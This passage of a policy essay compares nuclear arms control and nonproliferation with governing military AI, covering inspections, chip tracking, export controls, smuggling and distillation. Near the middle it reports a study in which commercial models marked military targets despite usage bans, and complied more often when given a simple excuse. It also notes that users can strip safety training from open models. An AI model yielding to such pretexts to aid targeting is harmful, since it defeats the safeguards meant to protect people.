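The order in which countries began their power and weapons programmes broadly supports Miller. More than 30 countries have run power reactors. By the usual dates, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began seeking weapons after they had started building their first power reactor, and of these only India and Pakistan succeeded. Israel and North Korea built bombs without ever having a commercial nuclear power station.

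### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann studied nuclear cooperation, while Miller studied power programmes. The research reactors in Tehran and India came from such cooperation but were not power programmes in Miller's sense. Both studies could be right if research reactors and training help bomb makers more than power stations do.

Cause is also hard to separate from motive. A government that already wants a bomb may ask for civilian help as cover, in which case the help would predict a weapons programme without causing it. Fuhrmann tries to address this with case studies, including India's, in which civilian help came before a firm decision to build weapons. Miller's results have the opposite problem, because suppliers may have preferred to sell power reactors to countries they already trusted. His finding might then reflect which countries bought reactors more than the effect of having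 them.

Finally, a large increase in a small risk can leave the risk small. In an invented example, a country without civilian help has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and help raises this to 0.6 per cent. Over 20 years, help would nearly triple the country's chance of starting one, from about 4 per cent to 11 per cent, but almost nine in ten recipients would still not start one in that time.

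All these results are fragile because there have been so few weapons programmes. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan, in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), point out that researchers disagree even about when some programmes began. With only about 20 cases, changing a few of those dates can change a result. Mark Bell (2016) tested many of the factors that earlier studies linked to proliferation and found that most did little to predict it. Miller could easily have missed a moderate effect in so small a sample, so his failure to find a significant one is weaker evidence than it would be with hundreds of cases.

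The safest conclusion is that enrichment and reprocessing carry a much greater risk of proliferation than power stations, with research reactors and training somewhere in between. This agrees with the enrichment arithmetic and the individual cases. A government deciding how to share AI would therefore need to know whether its offer was closer to electricity from a reactor or to an enrichment plant. It would learn little from asking whether civilian nuclear technology in general spreads weapons.

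### Why only nine states have the bomb

Forecasters in the early nuclear age expected countries that could build nuclear weapons to do so. Robichaud quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country able to make its own atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did. The other four, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, did not, despite their advanced industries.

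After India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since then, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. Robichaud says about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. Civilian technology has therefore spread the ability to make weapons much further than the weapons themselves.

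Like the Foreign Affairs essay, Robichaud gives the superpowers much of the credit, since their protection made weapons less useful to their allies. He adds that export controls made weapons slower and more expensive to build, and that the threat of sanctions or attack made trying riskier. But he thinks the belief that respectable countries do not acquire nuclear weapons may matter even more. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, for example, have signed a treaty keeping the region free of them.

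The influence of this belief is hard to measure. A country under American protection can easily say that it opposes nuclear weapons on principle, because it has little need for its own. But the belief probably has some effect, since many countries outside any nuclear alliance have not tried to build a bomb either.

Poor management has also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years. Hymans blames leaders who interfered with their scientists and engineers, but export controls probably slowed the later projects too, so poor management may not explain the whole difference.

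These restraints work best when a government that decides to build a weapon would still need years to do it, because other countries can use that time to offer protection or apply pressure. They also depend on inspectors knowing where to look. After discovering Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA wrote stricter rules that give its inspectors wider access, but these apply only to the 140 or so states that have accepted them.

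Saudi Arabia may be the next test of whether a civilian programme leads to weapons. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. Saudi Arabia is now seeking American help with civilian nuclear power. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, the proposed agreement would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice at sites that Saudi Arabia has declared, but not at undeclared sites like those where Iraq hid its enrichment programme.

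## Whether civilian and military uses can be told apart

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but they can't measure the government's plans for it. Even so, governments have agreed to limits on nuclear technology, and inspectors have often been able to check whether they comply. Whether similar limits could work for AI depends on how much outside inspectors can tell about a model's purpose, and on what else they would learn by inspecting it.

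### Why some technologies are hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, argues that two properties of a technology affect whether countries can agree to limit it. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Ships do many jobs, whereas long-range rockets do little except launch satellites and carry warheads.

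Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by asking whether the civilian and military versions of a technology differ physically or in how they are made, whether armed forces deploy the military version in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other. They judge integration by how many uses the technology has and how cheaply people can adapt it to new ones.

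When a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, cheating is harder to detect, so inspectors need more access. If the technology is also highly integrated, that access is riskier for the country they visit. Suppose two countries ban armed drones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that nobody was arming drones, but they would also learn how many drones the country could build in a war and how its companies design the drones' power systems. For a technology with both problems, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal more than a government will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

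They tested the idea on 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases. To make sure they had missed nothing important, they checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks.

| Civilian and military uses | Integration | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
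| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or narrow bans |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system |

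Rockets and satellites are the most informative cases, because the same two governments negotiated over them before and after the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

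Space weapons became harder to tell apart from civilian spacecraft. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but required no inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise an armed satellite. A decade later, armies and businesses both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless.

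Spy satellites also improved in the same years, and the Soviet missile force caught up with the American one. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the clearer picture to visible differences between the rockets, with little mention of better cameras. That is fairly good evidence for the rocket case. The totals in the table are weaker evidence, because only five cases fall in the dead zone and Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves. Countries may also have refused to limit drones and cyber weapons simply because they found them useful.

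### Why inspectors can check nuclear plants

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe think countries accept inspections anyway because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other technologies. An inspector in a power station learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, during talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They did not mention any danger to their defences, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they had no bomb.

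In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the inspections proposed in the Baruch Plan, which would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium that could have taken foreigners across much of the country. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, mostly visit plants that a government has already declared.

Inspectors can also track physical material. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that monitoring concentrates on fissile material because making it is easier to detect than assembling the weapon. If inspectors can show that all of a country's uranium is where it should be, they don't have to judge the government's intentions.

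Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and a government that let inspectors see the code could expose both military and commercial secrets. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does. They say that including these would have made their results look stronger, because no agreements limit them, but that countries had little to gain from limiting them anyway. The forecast therefore rests on AI's resemblance to drones and cyber weapons, which is close enough to make the forecast plausible.

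### Where military AI might look different

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology. The dilemma is that the same models make a country's economy more productive and its armed forces stronger, so a country that adopts them for business may look to its rivals as if it is arming. Hickey, who gives OpenAI as his affiliation, looks for signs of military purpose at each stage of development.

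| Stage | How easily an outsider can tell the uses apart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power | The same computers can simulate the climate or a war |
| Capabilities | Lower as models become more general | Long-term planning is useful to companies and to generals |
| Complete systems | Medium for software, high for hardware | A weapon has a fixed range and a limited set of jobs |
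| Deployment | Higher if armed forces use specialised models | A model that flies a drone has little in common with an office assistant |

The purpose of hardware is the easiest to identify because hardware is hard to repurpose. The American Aegis system, for example, can shoot down short- and medium-range missiles but works poorly against longer-range ones. The United States could therefore deploy it to show that it was worried about Iran without threatening Russia's long-range missiles. A more general AI model might learn to predict the path of any missile, but the interceptors would still have a limited range.

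Hickey also proposes a ratio to express how much civilian progress adds to military strength. If civilian models improve by x per cent and military capability rises by y per cent as a result, the ratio is y/x. Suppose civilian models improve by 20 per cent. If military capability rises by 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.1 and rivals can mostly ignore new commercial models. If it rises by 18 per cent, the ratio is 0.9 and every commercial release affects the military balance. Nobody has a good way to measure either percentage, but the ratio helps explain why the same model might worry a rival more in five years. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work.

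His model for an agreement is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both governments thought these missiles were destabilising, and both could recognise them. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. Vaynman and Volpe add that the inspections stopped after a set period, which limited what each side could learn about the other's forces. The treaty lasted until 2019.

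Hickey makes four proposals for AI:

- Countries could ban a few dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself.
- They could share test results, starting with allies and less sensitive subjects.
- They could use AI to search satellite images and sensor data for signs of cheating.
- They could limit the weapons to which anyone connects a model.

He also suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", whose members would test each other's models. Members of the original Open Skies Treaty flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military forces.

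Public models are the easiest to test, but testing them is also the least useful, because rivals can already try them. A government would be much more reluctant to let inspectors test a secret military model, and it could give them a weaker version. Hickey accepts that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner could change the software after they left. Limits on the weapons themselves are more promising. The INF Treaty worked because inspectors could count missiles, and they could still count them if the missiles used AI.

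### Commercial models in military service

Commercial models have moved into military work faster than Hickey's low ratio suggests. In summer 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was soon running in classified systems. The Romanian article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, published by Adevărul, repeats an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

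According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human involvement. The defence department wanted permission for every lawful use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop these limits. On 3 March he declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep its contractors from using Claude.

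Anthropic challenged the two orders in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other order by two votes to one. Gibbons's statement that courts found the label unlawful is therefore true of only one order. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

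The appeals court's reasoning matters to anyone who hopes that developers will keep civilian and military uses apart. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority found this reasonable and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have intended harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that it was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations, even if the company could not change the model afterwards.

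If the ruling stands, American officials can treat a limit that a company builds into its model as a security risk. The department's concern is understandable, since no army wants equipment that might not carry out an order in combat. But the ruling would give developers a strong commercial reason to leave out such limits, which are one of the few barriers between a civilian model and a weapon.

Limits in contracts may survive more easily. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits resemble those Anthropic refused to drop. The two companies may therefore disagree less about which uses to forbid than about who decides whether a particular operation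 breaks those limits. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

A rival country would learn little from any of these terms. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records that his publication, The Intercept, had to sue the government to get. Chinese officials have even less reason to trust a contract that has not been published.

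By September 2026 the department was also deploying "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In Hickey's scheme, specialised military models should make the uses easier to tell apart. However, tuning costs far less than the original training, and a developer could tune each new civilian model in the same way. An outsider who knew that tuned versions existed would still have to treat every improvement in the civilian model as a possible improvement in the military one.

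### Chinese military use of open models

A developer that releases a model's weights has no contract to enforce. In 2024 researchers at institutes linked to China's armed forces published a paper on ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence banned military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. Days after the news broke, Meta gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama.

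Chinese forces no longer need American models. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Businesses around the world also use DeepSeek's models, so foreign analysts can't infer much from the Chinese armed forces having them. Analysts can learn more from the vehicle, because satellites can photograph it and they can count how many Norinco builds.

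Hickey expected open models to make the problem worse, because users can undo the models' safety training. In 2024 he believed every company producing frontier models was American, so he also thought those companies' rules offered some protection. That protection has weakened as Chinese open models have come closer to the frontier.

### Sorting users instead of uses

Some developers now offer different versions of a model to different users. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable widely and restricts Mythos to approved users. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, while a small group of vetted users gets fuller access.

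Defenders looking for software flaws to repair and attackers looking for flaws to exploit do much the same work, so a company that can't separate the two uses might vet its users instead. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is available to American public-sector security teams that pass the company's checks, including for work covered by arms export rules, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. A hostile government would also value the speed that AI gives defenders. At the contractor Booz Allen, one analyst checked eight working systems in 12 days, a job that the firm says used to take a larger team several months.

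Restricted access and a cap on enrichment, such as the one in Iran's 2015 deal, both let ordinary users have a technology in a less dangerous form. But the cap limited what Iran produced, so while Iran kept to it, the country had no highly enriched uranium to steal or misuse. With Mythos or Astra, the full capability already exists and the developer decides who receives it, much as if a plant made weapons-grade uranium and diluted it for most of its customers.

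Outsiders can only partly check whether a use is civilian or military. IAEA inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium stock and measure its enrichment, and independent researchers can test a public AI model. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a study in which the American firm Vals AI asked commercial models to mark military targets in simulated drone images. Anthropic's rules had banned the use of Claude to build targeting software since 8 October 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 per cent of its responses to plain requests. Models that complied less often with plain requests did so more often when given a simple excuse. No automatic filter intervened for any company's model. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

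The models only marked pictures, which is different from building a weapon, and they did it badly. Claude Opus 5.5 marked a school beside a military compound in 69 per cent of its responses to real satellite images, which supports Hickey's doubts about reliability. But the study shows that a written ban can have no technical barrier behind it, and that outsiders can discover this. They can't run the same check on the versions a rival government would worry about most, which are those a company keeps for vetted customers or for itself.

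A safeguard on a model is also much easier to remove than a limit on enrichment. Iran's 2015 deal left other countries about a year to react, whereas a developer can switch off a filter or approve a new customer within minutes. Safeguards can weaken from one version to the next, so an inspector would have to repeat the tests with every release. Vals AI found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6 per cent of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent.

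Restricting access to an AI model can still help against criminals and terrorists. They can't order a company to change its settings, so it matters less how quickly the restrictions could be lifted. Restrictions also give security teams time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. This protection lasts only until someone steals the model's weights or releases an equally good open model. It reassures a foreign government much less, because the company's own government may be one of the approved customers.

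### Which lines outsiders could still check

Civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can track material without having to judge a government's intentions, whereas the same AI model can go from office work to military planning without any visible change. The problem is worst in intelligence analysis, planning, hacking and scientific research, where soldiers and civilians want the same skills. Inspectors of AI would most likely track computer chips in place of nuclear material, but they could know how many chips a country has without knowing what it uses them for.

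Countries could still limit the number of missiles or large combat drones that carry AI, because they can count these from satellites or at bases. A ban on autonomy would be much harder to check, because the same drone can wait for a person to approve each strike or choose its own targets, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update. The Anthropic dispute was partly about this limit, but the parties to a contract can argue over it in court, which rival governments could not do.

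Countries might also be able to limit specialised models that have few ordinary uses. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general models. Hickey warns that dangerous biological research can look much like necessary research, so inspectors would need close access. But if only a few laboratories use such models, that access would expose fewer unrelated secrets, as it does in nuclear plants. This advantage would disappear if general models became equally good at biology.

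For most other uses, Vaynman and Volpe, like Klyman and Piliero, suggest limiting governments' conduct instead of the technology. A ban on attacking hospitals or power grids with AI would not require inspecting the models, because the victims would notice the damage. They might not know who caused it, which Hickey considers a particular problem with cyberattacks. And a country could respond only after the attack, so this approach, like resilience, suits harms that people can survive.

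## Whether AI has an input as controllable as fissile material

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which inspectors can find, weigh and count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A similar input for AI would let governments control the technology without having to understand every model, and the best candidate is the specialised computer chip.

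### How inspectors account for nuclear material

For IAEA safeguards, operators divide a plant into areas and keep an account of the nuclear material in each one, much as a shop tracks its stock:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 50. It should then hold 410 kilograms. If inspectors measure 407, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap might come from theft, measurement error or residue in the pipes.

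The IAEA judges a gap in nuclear material accounts against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors typically visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. Baker cites critics who think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the official amounts. Others call the inspection timetable outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster.

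Inspectors can detect theft without measuring every container precisely. They check many containers quickly to catch a thief who takes a lot from a few, and measure a random sample with better instruments to catch one who takes a little from many. If a thief has taken material from 50 of 1,000 containers, each random pick has a 95 per cent chance of being an untouched container. The chance that 45 picks are all untouched is about 0.95 to the power of 45, or 10 per cent. Inspectors would therefore catch the thief about nine times out of ten, which is roughly the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive material.

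### What safeguards have missed

Accounting works less well when material flows through a plant as liquid or powder. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. Officials attributed the shortfall to losses into waste and overestimates of what the spent fuel had contained, and nobody has shown that any of the plutonium was stolen.

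Baker found no case up to early 2023 of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. The serious failures involved plants that inspectors didn't know about. The IAEA failed to notice Iraq's secret programme, some of which took place in buildings next to declared ones, and secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Baker looks at four countries where the IAEA later investigated undeclared plants. In three of them, the agency learned about the sites mainly or entirely from foreign intelligence services.

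Nuclear controls depend on accurate records of nuclear material at known sites, and on spies and satellites to find undeclared ones. Controls on AI chips would need both.

### How chips compare with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares four inputs to AI: computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. It rates each on how easily governments could detect it, how easily they could measure it, how easily its owner could keep others from using it, and how few suppliers it has. Only computing power rates highly on all four criteria. Data and algorithms are very hard to withhold once someone has published them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption method RSA.

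Sastry and colleagues compare making chips to mining uranium, and training a model to enriching it. They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because the material being processed is data, and chips are the equipment that processes it. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. Ordinary nuclear safeguards focus on uranium rather than centrifuges, so the closest precedent for tracking chips may be the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Under that deal, according to Baker, inspectors monitored the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones.

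Fewer companies supply advanced chips than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier. This makes chips easier to control, but the advantage may not last. Nobody can invent a substitute for uranium-235 or plutonium in a fission bomb, but other countries can learn to make chips, and AI Frontiers points out that export controls give them more reason to try.

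A single chip is harder to detect than nuclear material because it isn't radioactive and leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. A large data centre is much easier to find because it uses so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. Making one bomb's worth of uranium a year takes about 5,360 of these units, or roughly 30 kilowatts on average. The data centre needs more than 800 times as much power. However, a satellite photograph can't show whether its computers are training an AI model or running ordinary business software.

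Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material, because they are separate objects and don't leave residue in pipes. The sampling method works just as well for them. If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips are missing, 45 random checks have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing it, whether the building should hold 1,000 chips or 100,000. Smaller thefts are harder to catch, and if only 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors would need about 2,300 checks for the same chance.

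Fissile material lasts far longer than chips. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, whereas big technology companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. A country that couldn't buy new chips would fall behind as its old ones aged, and a smuggled chip matters less in the long run than stolen plutonium. But inspectors would have to keep updating their records as companies replaced their machines.

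The number of chips in civilian use makes control harder. The IAEA monitors about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, while Nvidia alone sells millions of AI chips a year. Inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only about 140 of these in 2023. They recommend exempting ordinary computers from any controls, which protects people's privacy but leaves a gap that grows as those computers improve.

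### Checking what chips are used for

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, inspectors could check compliance with a treaty on large-scale AI training without facing harder problems than nuclear inspectors have already solved. Each advanced chip would have an identifier and would record its activity in a way that nobody could secretly alter. Inspectors would monitor chip factories for unreported production, perhaps from just outside the gates, as American and Soviet monitors once did at each other's missile factories. At data centres, they would choose identifiers at random, ask to see the matching chips and check them for tampering.

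Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed one way for the chips to record their activity. While training a model, a chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could then check, without taking the model away, whether the run had followed the rules.

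Baker responds to the likely objections with nuclear precedents. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their nuclear missile bases. Companies may fear spying, but under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads under soft covers that hid the design. Baker roughly estimates that the inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less. No agency yet has the legal powers to carry them out, but nuclear safeguards also started small, with research reactors, and then expanded.

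These precedents are more convincing for counting chips than for checking what the chips compute, and Baker accepts that such checks have no obvious nuclear counterpart. The argument assumes that engineers will first develop a secure and affordable way to check computations without exposing companies' secrets. If they do, inspections may reveal much less than Vaynman and Volpe expect. Without such a method, an agency could account for every chip and still miss a forbidden training run.

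A later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), proposes six layers of verification. One uses functions built into the chips. These would show most clearly what the chips were doing, but companies might have to replace insecure chips. Two more layers use equipment that inspectors could add to existing machines: sensors that measure things like power use, and taps on the connections between chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

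*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that checking many agreements is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon, but that most of the methods need years of research first. It predicts that checking will get harder as algorithms improve and training is spread across many sites.

### When the same capability needs fewer chips

Chip inspections would become much less useful if training a dangerous model took only a handful of chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount needed had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, the amount would fall to a hundredth of today's level in about four and a half years. Some later estimates of the rate are much higher, which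 would shorten that time.

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. About 2,900 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could do 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days.

| How much less compute each year | Time until the run needs a hundredth as much | H100 chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
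| 3 times less | 4.2 years | 107 |
| 6 times less | 2.6 years | 13 |
| 16 times less | 1.7 years | 1 |

A training run a hundredth the size of the original would need only 29 chips, which fit into four ordinary AI servers. The table's figures hold only if each rate continues, and the fastest may not. Some of the savings also come from training small models on the answers of larger ones, which works only if somebody has already built the larger model.

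In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global limit on the size of training runs. They accept that any fixed limit would soon be out of date, so they suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches the same performance with less computing power. The limit would then continue to apply to the same level of capability, but inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Even at the slowest rate in the table, they would be looking for a few dozen chips after four years.

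The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. Enrichment has become easier, since centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that the old diffusion plants did. Skilled designers can also make a bomb with less material than the IAEA's significant quantity, and an eighth of it is enough if critics are right. But a fission bomb still needs enough material to sustain an explosive chain reaction, and even an eightfold reduction is much smaller than a hundredfold fall within a few years. A limit on a country's uranium can therefore stay useful for decades.

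Someone who copies a finished model's weights doesn't need to do the training run, whereas someone who obtains a bomb design still has to make the fissile material. Running a single copy of the model takes perhaps only a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues.

### Export controls, smuggling and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with connections between chips slow enough to meet the limit. It could sell the H800 to China legally until the government tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek was still able to train V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s.

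The US has since loosened its rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case for the H200, the chip that Amodei and Huang argued about. It limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Sellers must provide information about their buyers, but no international agency counts the chips after they arrive, whereas the IAEA would count nuclear material.

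Smugglers have also supplied China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached the country illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s and belonged to one buyer, that buyer could carry out 48 training runs like the one above at the same time. The wide range shows how poorly the chips are tracked. A nuclear inspector this uncertain about the number of missing centrifuges would have no useful control over enrichment.

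In December 2025, American prosecutors said one smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. President Trump announced his decision on H200 sales the same day.

A developer without enough chips can also use distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But the method is well known, and chip controls do little to stop it, because the developer's main cost is buying answers.

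Openly released models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* that they were about a year behind. A new analysis in October 2025, using a different measure, put the average gap at about three months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, gave a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These gaps suggest that people outside the leading companies can soon get similar capabilities without buying the chips to train a model themselves. They don't measure how well export controls work, because American companies with plenty of chips also release open models.

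### How much a delay helps

Supporters of chip controls can accept most of this and still think the controls are worthwhile. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may mainly affect when people get a capability and who gets it first. If so, the controls have to slow access to the most advanced models, and it matters less that last year's models become cheap.

Chips remain important for this purpose because better algorithms help the leaders too. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's computing power and can't get more. If algorithms improve threefold each year and both sides can use them, the country will match the leader's current models in about two years. But Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power behind notable models had been doubling about every six months. If the leader kept up that pace, it would by then be using about 18 times today's amount. DeepSeek's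 founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle.

This is a good reply if the danger is that a rival takes the lead. It's weaker if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a deadly virus, because that ability is no less dangerous when better models exist. Delaying it helps only if people use the time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues want the developers with the most computing power to help build defences before everyone else catches up. Software companies could repair many flaws in three to eight months, but governments would struggle to prepare for an engineered pandemic in that time.

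## Whether accidents and attacks are separate problems

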